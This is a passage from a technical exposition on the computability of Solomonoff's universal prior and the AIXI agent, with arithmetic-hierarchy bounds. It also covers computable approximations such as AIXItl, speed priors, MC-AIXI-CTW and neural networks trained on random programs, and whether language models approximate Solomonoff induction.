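| $M$ | $\Sigma_1$, not $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$, not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| $M$, normalised | $\Delta_2$, not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ | $\Delta_2$, not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| Only programs that print forever | $\Pi_2$, not $\Delta_2$* | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$* |
| The same, normalised | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$* | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$* |

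*Lower bound proven only for a specially chosen universal machine.

$M(x)$ is lower semicomputable because an algorithm can compute a running total that never decreases and converges to $M(x)$. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* had already classified $M$ this way, using the older term "enumerable".

A prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both terms can only rise as more programs are found, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far that print $x$ have a total weight of 1/4, and half of that weight comes from programs that print a 1 next. The estimated ratio is then 1/2. If a new program of weight 1/4 prints $x$ and then a 0, the estimate falls to 1/4. If another program of weight 1/4 prints $x$ and then a 1, the estimate returns to 1/2. The estimates still converge, because the numerator and denominator both converge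 and $M(x)$ is never zero.

Unlike $M$, its normalised version cannot be approximated from below by a program. If it could, lower bounds on the probabilities of some strings would give upper bounds on others, because the normalised probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1. For example, if a first bit of 0 had probability at least 0.69 and a first bit of 1 at least 0.30, each probability would be known to within 0.01. The normalised prior would then be computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. This reasoning doesn't apply to the unnormalised $M$, whose values sum to less than 1 because some programs never print anything. The predictions are only limit computable with or without normalisation.

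The third version seems attractive because all its hypotheses predict something at every step, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can, in general, filter out programs that stop printing. In the four-program toy machine, one program printed a 0 and then nothing more. Leaving it out lowers the probability that the first bit is 0 from 7/8 to 3/4.

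One could approach the probability of $x$ under this version by taking the weight of all programs that print $x$, then of those that print $x$ and at least one more bit, then at least two more, and so on. These weights fall towards the right value, but a computer can approximate each of them only from below. A program that has printed nothing for a while may have stopped for good, in which case its weight should be removed, or it may only be slow. Whether a program keeps printing forever is again a question of the form "for all $n$ there is a step".

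To prove that this version is not limit computable, Leike and Hutter built a universal machine that works as follows, in slightly simplified form. If the input is $n+1$ ones followed by a zero, the machine prints those bits, then prints another 0 each time the $n$-th program on a fixed list prints a bit. If the input begins with 00, it runs an ordinary universal program, and if it begins with 01, it runs the same program but flips every output bit.

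For $n = 3$, the strings to compare are 11110 and 00001. Ordinary programs contribute equally to both, because each has a mirror image of the same length, so only the unusual program with input 11110 can make a difference. If the third program on the list prints forever, so does this one, and the difference is $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. Otherwise the difference is zero. With converging estimates of both probabilities, we could therefore determine in the limit which programs print forever. This is impossible, so no such estimates exist. Under $M$ itself, the unusual program counts as soon as it has printed 11110, even if it prints nothing more. Whether the result holds for every universal machine is an open question.

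### Choosing between equally good actions

AIXI must compare the expected rewards of different actions. These expected rewards are limit computable if rewards are never negative and the agent weights each reward by the probability that it will arrive. Like a prediction, each expected reward is a ratio. The computer's estimate of the numerator rises as it looks further ahead and finds more programs, and the denominator is the probability of the history so far.

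Converging estimates are enough to choose between two actions with different values, because the better action's estimate eventually stays ahead. If the values are equal, the lead can keep changing forever. Suppose two levers are both worth exactly 1/2. The estimate for the left lever reaches 0.49, then the right reaches 0.495, then the left 0.499, then the right 0.4995, and so on. A rule such as "in a tie, pull left" doesn't help a computer that can't tell whether there is a tie. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the best policy may therefore lie one level above the values, at $\Delta_3$.

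*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), which combines and revises two papers from 2015, uses a specially designed environment to show how hard ties can be to break. One action is certain to give a reward of 1 forever. The other is worth the same only if, for all $i$, search number $i$ succeeds, and otherwise it is worth less. If the agent prefers the second action in a tie, computing its choice requires answering a $\Pi_2$ question. But always taking the first action is also optimal in this environment and trivial to compute. So the difficulty comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties, and the example doesn't show that acting well is this hard.

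An ε-optimal policy avoids the problem because it only has to be within ε of the best possible value. It can keep its current choice of action until another action's estimated value is higher by some margin. Since the estimates converge, the choice changes only finitely often, and the final choice is worse than the best action by at most the margin. To keep the losses over all steps below ε in total, the margin can start at ε/4 and halve at each step. Leike and Hutter add that ε itself may shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent's value approaches the optimum.

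An ε-optimal policy is computable for an agent that already knows its environment, if that environment is computable and never ends, because the agent only needs to look a finite number of steps ahead. If each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, rewards more than 44 steps ahead make up less than 1 per cent of the total weight. With two actions and two possible percepts, a computer would have to consider about $3 \times 10^{26}$ histories. The exactly optimal policy is still only known to be limit computable, because estimates of finite accuracy cannot confirm that two actions are exactly equal in value.

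### Rewards before the end

The other difficulty comes from environments that may stop producing percepts. Hutter's book defined the value of a policy by adding up the rewards of each history up to step $m$, multiplying by the probability that the history lasts that long, and letting $m$ grow:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}} \nu(e_{1:m} \mid e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{1:m})\,(\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m)$$

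Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. (Both formulas here leave out a factor that scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.) It is the natural extension of the search that chess programs use, and Hutter's formula for a lifetime of $m$ steps has the same form, since it includes only programs that produce every percept up to step $m$. The alternative is the recursive value, which multiplies each reward by the probability that the history lasts until that reward:

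$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{t:k}} \gamma_k r_k\,\nu(e_{1:k} \mid e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$$

Leike and Hutter show the difference with an environment in which only the first action matters. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Let ε be 1/100 and let the first reward count in full. After α, no history lasts two steps, so the iterative value leaves out the reward of 1 and is 0. After β, the history is certain to last forever, so the iterative value is 1/100. The iterative agent therefore takes β and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had. The recursive values are 1 for α and 1/100 for β, so the recursive agent takes α.

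The ending need not be immediate or certain to have this effect. Suppose that an environment pays 1 at every step but has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each one. The probability of lasting $m$ steps tends to zero, so the iterative value is 0. With the 10 per cent discount, the recursive value is about 0.92 on a scale where 1 means full reward forever. An iterative agent would give this up for any reward, however small, in an environment that never ends. In an environment that certainly never ends, the two values are equal. (Whether an ending amounts to the agent's death is a separate matter, which Leike and Hutter leave open.)

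They had a further reason to prefer the recursive value. Its sum can only rise as the computer looks further ahead and finds more rewards. The iterative sum can also fall, because a history that ends drops out of it, along with the rewards already received. For an agent with an endless future, computing the iterative value then poses the same problem as excluding every program that stops printing.

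Wyeth and Hutter later refined the result for the recursive value. They show that before the agent has any history, this value is lower semicomputable if the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative. It can lose this property if rewards can be negative, or after updating on a history, because updating again requires dividing by a probability. They state that their result does not directly improve the one for ε-optimal AIXI, which needed only limit-computable values.

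### What the proofs establish for AIXI

A problem is $\Sigma_1$-hard if a program could translate every $\Sigma_1$ question into a case of it. Solving such a problem would therefore also solve the halting problem. Hardness at the other levels is defined in the same way. The table combines results from the 2015 paper on AIXI and its later version.

| Agent | Optimal: upper bound | Optimal: lower bound | ε-optimal: upper bound | ε-optimal: lower bound |
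|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | $\Delta_2$ | none given | $\Delta_1$ | none needed |
| Recursive AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard* | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard* |
| Iterative AIXI, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard* | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard* |
| Iterative AIXI, endless future | $\Delta_4$ | $\Pi_2$-hard* | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard* |

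*For a specially chosen universal machine. Optimal AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine.

For a single lifetime of ten steps, say, the best policy is a finite table of histories and actions, and some program contains that table even if nobody can identify it. The results in the row for a finite lifetime therefore concern one program that has to find the best policy for every lifetime.

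The proof for ε-optimal AIXI builds the halting problem into the agent's prior. Leike and Hutter took an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ until the agent has observed $n$ ones followed by a zero. After that, action α gives reward 1/2 forever. Action β gives reward 1 forever if the $n$-th program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. They gave this environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight 1/8, and showed that the result is again a universal mixture.

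If the program halts, β gains at least $1/2 \times (1 - 1/2) = 1/4$ from the special environment. The rest of the mixture can cancel at most 1/8, so β is ahead by at least 1/8. If the program doesn't halt, α is ahead by at least 1/8 for the same reason. A policy within 1/9 of the best therefore has to choose correctly, and its choices solve the halting problem. This proof doesn't involve a tie, so it avoids the weakness of the earlier one, but it depends on a prior designed to give the special environment a large weight.

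For an iterative agent with an endless future, the environment after β is different. It carries out a series of searches and gives a reward of 1 each time one succeeds. If a search never finds anything, no further percept arrives, and the environment has ended. The iterative value of β is high if all the searches succeed and zero if even one fails, so even an ε-optimal agent must answer a $\Pi_2$ question to choose well. With the recursive value, a failure at the millionth search would hardly matter, because the earlier rewards would still count and discounting makes the later ones negligible. A recursive agent needs the results of only the first few searches, which converging guesses can supply.

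These bounds support less than the abstract of the 2015 paper suggests. The abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable and "thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". For iterative AIXI with an endless future, the $\Pi_2$ result proves this, at least on a chosen universal machine. For recursive AIXI, the lower bound is only $\Sigma_1$-hardness, which is compatible with limit computability because the halting problem is limit computable. The upper bound of $\Delta_3$ doesn't settle the question either, because $\Delta_3$ includes both problems that are limit computable and problems that are not.

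The later version doesn't close this gap. Leike and Hutter rewrote their main results in terms of the recursive value, which they consider the right one, but the bounds for recursive AIXI remained the same. The abstract of the version published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2018 still states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. But ε-optimal recursive AIXI is limit computable, and these papers don't show whether the exact version is. The environment with the sure action doesn't settle the question, because AIXI's mixture also contains every other environment, and a tiny difference among those would break the tie.

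The journal version also corrects a problem that Manlio Valenti found in the proof of the upper bound for the iterative value, and the bound stays the same. One question it leaves open is how often iterative AIXI faces a tie. If some universal mixture led to only finitely many ties, a program could store the right choices, and the upper bound would be lower.

The results for AIXI also depend on a detail in the definition of an environment. The results assume that a program can approximate from below the probability of the whole sequence of percepts. If the definition instead required this for the probability of the next percept given the history, the results would still hold for an agent that knows its environment. But the mixture over all such environments would no longer be lower semicomputable, so the results for AIXI would not carry over.

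### Whether a useful ideal must be limit computable

Leike and Hutter assume that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because a theoretical answer is useless if an ordinary computer can't approximate it. Leike (2016) repeats the requirement in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption is reasonable at first sight. If an ideal is not limit computable, no single program will get closer and closer to it in every case, however much time it has.

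The requirement of limit computability also gave Leike and Hutter a reason to replace the iterative value, which turned out to throw away rewards too. They then applied the requirement to BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed because AIXI explores too little. BayesExp spends some periods gathering information and otherwise acts to collect reward. The exact version is at most $\Delta_3$, and Leike and Hutter expect that it isn't limit computable. By using approximately optimal policies with shrinking errors, they obtained a limit-computable agent that keeps BayesExp's main guarantee. In every computable environment, including random ones, the average gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero if the agent's horizon grows slowly enough. Geometric discounting, such as 10 per cent a step, meets this condition.

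An ideal can be useful without being limit computable, as long as some limit-computable method comes close to it in the respect that matters. If exact AIXI turned out not to be limit computable because of ties between actions, ε-optimal AIXI would still be just as good a guide. The prior restricted to programs that print forever is another example. Every computable distribution can be sampled by a program that prints forever, so this prior still dominates all computable distributions, which is the property that makes $M$ work. After normalisation, its predictions also converge to the true probabilities on data from a computable source. It therefore agrees with $M$ on such data in the long run, although on some universal machines only $M$'s predictions are limit computable.

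Limit computability does not make an ideal useful in practice either, because any program that stops the approximation and predicts from it still has a fooling sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that, as a result, a common defence of Solomonoff's prior may not carry over to computable approximations. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary universal machine, and defenders often reply that the priors for different machines almost surely converge to the same predictions. They converge because each prior gives at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives. Two computable approximations need not have this relation, since each gives probability zero to its own fooling sequence and may give positive probability to the other's.

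For example, one predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin flip, while another is certain that every bit will be zero. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it probability 1. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that covers the general case. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they learn from the same data.

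One could allow only approximations that rule out the same outcomes. But each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so the group would have to exclude certain computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. Neth shows that permanent disagreement is possible, but not how often it would occur between approximations people would actually choose. Neither of the two predictors in the simple case is a serious attempt to approximate $M$.

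## What computable approximations do and what they lose

A program that approximates Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI has to leave something out. Some designs keep every kind of program as a hypothesis but limit how long it may run, or give slow programs less weight. Others use only a narrow class of hypotheses that a computer can handle exactly. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on the output of random programs, hoping the networks will learn to predict as the universal prior does.

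### A search for proofs within fixed limits

Hutter's 2000 paper introducing AIXI also included a computable agent, AIXItl. The name refers to its limits on computation time per action ($t$) and program length in bits ($l$).

Hutter considered applying such limits to the environments, which is the obvious approach, but rejected it because the search would take too long. The agent's mixture would contain only environments with programs of at most $l$ bits that run within time $t$, and the agent would still search through all possible futures. This would take about $2^l$ times as long as the same search by an agent that already knew its environment. In chess, an agent that knows the rules and searches exhaustively plays very badly if it has to move in a reasonable time, and the restricted agent would need about $2^l$ times as long to match it.

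AIXItl restricts the policies instead. It considers every program of at most $l$ bits that could choose the agent's actions. Each program outputs an action and a number, called its claim, for the total reward it will collect if it stays in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim.

A bad program could win every time by printing a huge number. AIXItl therefore admits a program $p$ only with a proof that it never overstates its value, which means that

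$$w_k^p \;\le\; V_k^{p\xi}$$

at every step $k$ and for every history. Here $w_k^p$ is the claim, and $V_k^{p\xi}$ is the expected reward under the universal mixture ξ if $p$ chooses all actions from step $k$ on. Nobody can compute $V_k^{p\xi}$ exactly, but some claims are provably below it. If rewards are never negative, a program can approximate the value from below, stop after a fixed number of steps and claim only what it has found so far, because more searching could only raise the estimate. With longer searches, such claims come arbitrarily close to the best possible value. (To keep this property, Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history, which is the same for every program.)

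The agent works as follows:

1. Before the first action, it generates every string of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a third limit, and checks whether the string is a formal proof that some program never overstates its value.
2. It keeps the proven programs of at most $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs all of these programs on the history so far. If a program hasn't answered within time $t$, its claim counts as 0.
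4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

The search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each action afterwards takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and $t$ is a million steps, one action takes about $10^{36}$ steps, or 40 billion years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

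Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the limits that has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. Here "at least as good" means that, at every history, the claim AIXItl acts on is at least as high as the other program's claim, so the theorem compares claims rather than the rewards actually received. For example, program A may prove that it will collect a reward of 10 if it stays in control. One step later, A may be unable to justify any claim in time, so program B takes over with a claim of 1. If B can't continue A's plan, the agent may end up with 1. Hutter saw this difficulty and compared it to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He expected less trouble in tasks that fall into separate episodes, such as a series of games.

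The theorem also doesn't cover programs that act well but can't justify high claims in time, or those whose proofs are too long or don't exist. Hutter illustrates the effect of the time limit with the task of decrypting a message given only the public key. The rule is to find the prime factors of the key and use them to decode the message. AIXI would learn this rule easily because it is short, and although it is extremely slow to run, AIXI ignores running time. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its preparation, but this would take impractically long.

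A simple environment defeats AIXItl completely. The program for AIXItl is short, since apart from fixed instructions it only has to contain the three limits. A short program can therefore produce the environment from the proof that AIXI is uncomputable, now built around AIXItl, which pays only after the agent departs from AIXItl's policy. AIXItl gets nothing in this environment. If there are two actions, left and right, then either "always left" or "always right" gets the full reward from the first step. (This environment takes longer to run than any program AIXItl considers, which also matters for whether AIXItl can represent itself.)

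### Priors that charge for running time

A speed prior has no fixed time limit, but it gives a program less weight the longer the program runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds on its errors and cost, and introduced a variant. Up to a constant factor in the first formula, the two priors are

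$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sums include every program $p$ that prints $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is Schmidhuber's prior and $S_{Kt}$ is the variant. Under $S_{Kt}$, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program of 20 bits that takes about a million steps has the same weight as one of 30 bits that takes about a thousand. Schmidhuber's prior counts the length twice, so it gives the shorter program about a thousand times the weight of the other.

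These priors are computable because they penalise running time. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps can add only a little weight later, which gives an error bound that $M$ lacks. Schmidhuber's prior comes from a search in phases, where phase $i$ runs every program of length $\ell \le i$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. After $k$ phases, the missing weight is at most $2^{-k}$. Forty phases take about $9 \times 10^{13}$ steps and leave an error of less than one in a trillion. The bound for $S_{Kt}$ is weaker because it penalises long programs less. It is $2/(k+1)$, or about 5 per cent after forty phases.

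Filan and colleagues showed that computing a string's probability under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ to within a given percentage takes at most exponential time in the string's length. For $S_{Kt}$, their algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

Most of the prediction guarantee still holds if a fast program generates the data. Suppose a program of $k$ bits prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. $S_{Kt}$ gives these bits a probability of at least $2^{-k}/n^2$, so the error probabilities add up to at most $k \ln 2 + 2\ln n$. For a 100-bit program, this bound is about 97 after a million bits of data and 111 after a billion. Under $M$, the bound is about 69 however long the sequence. All these figures ignore constants.

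$S_{Kt}$ also works for random sources if some program can estimate their probabilities in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of $L$ over $n$ bits, the expected loss of a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ is at most $2D + 2\sqrt{LD}$ higher, where $D$ grows like the logarithm of $n$. For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound only for sequences without randomness, and they suspect that the corresponding result for random sources is false. A random string of $n$ bits usually needs a program of about $n$ bits. Schmidhuber's prior counts that length twice, which multiplies the string's probability by another factor of about $2^{-n}$, so the bound allows errors at a fixed fraction of all steps.

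Neither prior guarantees good predictions for sequences that only slow programs can print. If printing $n$ bits takes $2^n$ steps, the error bound for $S_{Kt}$ grows by about 0.69 per bit, while guessing by coin flips gives only 0.5 errors per bit on average, so the bound is worthless however short the program is. Filan and colleagues also used the diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If one could, its fooling sequence would be computable in polynomial time, but the theorem allows only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

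If a program $p$ prints a sequence in polynomial time, computing the next prediction of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on that sequence also takes polynomial time. But the running time in the proof includes a constant factor of $2^{2\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. For a 100-bit program, that factor is about $10^{60}$. Vladimir Vovk described a predictor in 1989 that always runs in polynomial time, but its user must fix in advance how complex and how slow the sources may be, and it can fail on sources just beyond those limits.

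*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows how efficient prediction would be possible if estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity were feasible. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. The assumption conflicts with what most cryptographers believe. A stream cipher turns a secret key of, say, 128 bits into a long string that should look like coin flips to every fast program. Anyone who could estimate time-bounded complexity well could tell that a short, fast program prints the string. $M$ and $S_{Kt}$ would both learn to predict the cipher, making few errors relative to the string's length. A practical predictor that did the same would break the cipher. So probably no predictor people can run will learn to predict the cipher's output, even though a short program can produce it in an instant.

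### Context trees in place of programs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up the class of all programs and built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that ran on an ordinary workstation. It uses less computationally demanding methods than AIXI both to learn what its environment is like and to plan what to do in it.

For learning, it uses prediction suffix trees. Such a tree looks at the most recent bit, then at the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit. The agent estimates that probability by counting what followed the same recent bits before:

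$$\frac{\text{ones} + \tfrac12}{\text{ones} + \text{zeros} + 1}$$

This is close to Laplace's rule, which never learns to predict the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. A tree that uses the previous bit keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. After a 1 has followed a 0 ten times in this sequence, the tree gives a probability of about 95 per cent to a 1 following the next 0.

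The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it mixes all trees up to a maximum depth $D$ and gives simpler trees more weight. With $D = 2$ there are five trees. The one that doesn't use the past gets a weight of 1/2, and each of the other four gets 1/8. With $D = 5$ there are 458,330 trees, and the agent used depths between 32 and 96. Context tree weighting makes this feasible by computing the exact mixture in time proportional to $D$ for each bit. The agent uses a separate mixture for each bit of the percept. Its past actions are among the inputs to the trees, but the trees don't predict its actions.

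For planning, AIXI considers every possible future. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with nine possible actions, 19,683 possible observations and nine steps of planning, there are about $10^{47}$ futures even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW samples some of them instead. It imagines an action, draws a percept from its current model, and continues in this way up to its horizon. It records the total reward and then starts another simulation. At a history $h$ that it has already reached in earlier simulations, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

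$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward found so far, $m$ is the number of steps left, rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $T$ counts earlier visits. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. Beyond the part of the future that it has explored, the agent simulates random actions. With ever more simulations, the estimates converge to those of a full search. (Self-AIXI, a later agent, replaces much of the planning with predictions of its own actions.)

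The learning guarantee still holds for environments that a set of context trees can describe, so the average squared error in the estimated value of any fixed policy tends to zero. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum under three conditions: the environment's rules never change, the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, and the agent can recover from any mistake. No such guarantee is possible for AIXI's larger class of environments. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem it uses covers only countable classes of environments.

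They tested the agent on small games, measuring its average reward over 5,000 steps after a training period. They also tried a simpler planner that compares possible next actions by simulating random play after each one. In the last column, the figure for poker is the known optimum, and the other figures follow from the rules of the games.

| Game | Training steps | Simulations per action | Average reward | Simpler planner | Best possible |
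|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 | – |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 | – |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 | – |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
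| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In the tiger game, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the door to the gold earns 10, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. The agent can listen first, which loses 1 and identifies the right door 85 per cent of the time. The best policy is to listen until one door has two more signals in its favour than the other. The agent scored slightly above the best long-run average because it was lucky over the 5,000 steps. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The agent should play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper in the next round, which is certain to win. It can do this in a quarter of the rounds, and it learned to do so.

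Veness and colleagues report near-optimal play in all eight games, and the agent did at least as well as two rival learning methods. But these games hardly test planning, since the simpler planner did much worse only in the extended tiger game, where the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. The agent also learned slowly. It took half a million steps for noughts and crosses against an opponent that moves at random, and five million for a poker game with three cards.

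The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent saw only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and signs of food. The game has about $10^{60}$ states, and its best policy is unknown. The agent learned to avoid running into walls, look for food and flee from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

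The agent also lost AIXI's built-in reason to explore. In the experiments it planned two to twelve steps ahead, often too few to benefit from new information, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions during training. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect this agent to handle real images or sound.

Context trees learn even simple rules poorly when the relevant information is far back in the history. Suppose that at each step the environment shows a random bit and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action matches the bit shown 20 steps earlier. A program of a few lines can express this rule, but a context tree has to branch on everything that came in between before it reaches the relevant bit. There are over a million possible strings of 20 observed bits, and the tree has to learn about each of them separately. If the delay is 40 steps, and the action, observation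 and reward take three bits per step, the relevant bit lies outside even a 96-bit memory and the agent can only guess.

### Networks trained on random programs

No program can compute $M$, but apart from programs that never finish, it is easy to sample from $M$ by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording the output. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on such samples. A network reads the beginning of an output and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Training lowers its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred.

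With unlimited samples, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For the four-program toy machine from the beginning, two out of three outputs that start with 0 and continue have another 0 next. A network trained on these outputs should therefore learn to predict 0 with probability 2/3, which is the normalised prediction of the toy prior. After training, the network can predict without running any programs.

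Sampling in practice requires limits on program length, running time and output length. As these limits and the number of samples grow, the sample frequencies converge to the universal prior. For the network to converge as well, it must be able to represent the prior, and training must find the right settings. Grau-Moya and colleagues called these assumptions unrealistic and noted that they make the conclusion a tautology. They also proved that the prior stays universal if the random programs come from almost any computable distribution that gives every program a nonzero probability. This allowed them to favour interesting programs, whose share rose by a factor of 137.

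The experiments used a programming language with only seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared several kinds of recurrent network, which process one symbol at a time and update a memory, with transformers, which process all earlier symbols together and underlie most large language models. They also trained networks on two easier sources, random context trees and a set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

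Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for context trees, so the networks could be compared with it exactly. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, came close. Networks can therefore learn to average over a large class of hypotheses almost perfectly. The largest transformer did best on the 15 tasks.

For random programs, there was no exact standard, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor $M$, based on the length of a shortened version of the program that printed the sequence. Every network did better than this limit without knowing the program. But $M$ also does at least as well as the limit, because it adds up the weights of all programs that print the sequence, so the result doesn't show how close the networks come to $M$.

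Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better on the other two sources than expected without learning. Transformers improved most on the 15 tasks, though the gain in accuracy was small, and LSTMs improved most on context trees.

The clearest failure was on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length used in training, where transformers did badly and LSTMs held up better. A predictor that gets worse after a certain length no longer has $M$'s fixed limit on the total error. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

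Such a network also has a fooling sequence with a short description. Programs generate all the training data, so a training script with a fixed random seed determines the finished network, and the fooling sequence is only slightly more complex than the script. If the script takes 20 kilobytes, $M$ would learn the sequence with an expected total of about 110,000 errors, apart from a constant, while the network would keep making errors forever.

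Later work has mainly looked at whether random programs produce useful training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) shows in experiments that a model can be trained on randomly generated data before the task is known. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a similar small language and searches for programs whose outputs will serve as training data. Even if the data is useful, the trained network may not approximate $M$ well, since it may benefit from patterns common to many tasks without weighing programs correctly.

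Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer on random programs. It learned to execute a given program step by step, using a method for managing its limited working space. It then ran programs written by people, including binary addition and multiplication. Solomonoff induction has to solve the much harder reverse problem of finding, from the output alone, the programs that could have printed it.

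The theory for imperfect networks is less developed. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies how robust learned universal predictors are, describes moving beyond perfect representation and training as an important open direction.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

A large language model also predicts the next symbol from everything before it, and it can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see this ability as a sign that the model roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed the connection for transformers in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, and Wan and Mei (2025) proposed it for large language models in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors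 Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the connection in its title.

The dispute depends on what "approximate" means. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a language model gives to a text $x$. Because the model is a computable predictor, dominance implies that for some positive constant $c$ and every $x$

$$M(x) \;\ge\; c\,P(x).$$

This says nothing special about language models, since the same is true of Laplace's rule. Wan and Mei's construction builds the trained weights into the universal machine. This makes $c$ larger, because a short program can then use the weights, but the inequality still points the same way. To share $M$'s guarantees, the model would have to satisfy

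$$P(x) \;\ge\; c\,M(x).$$

No computable predictor satisfies the inequality, because it fails on the sequence constructed to fool that predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a stronger conclusion from Sterkenburg (2018), that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. A computable approximation can have weaker versions of these properties, as the error bound for $S_{Kt}$ shows, but they have to be proved for that particular predictor.

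Some researchers base the connection on simplicity instead. A neural network with random weights is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, which may help explain why trained networks work well on new data. Sterkenburg, discussing research on small networks that compute functions of a few bits, doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat their preference for simple functions as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. His objection seems right, because context tree weighting also prefers simple hypotheses and still fails on the game with a delay of 40 steps. The universal prior's guarantees follow only if the preference for simplicity extends to all programs.

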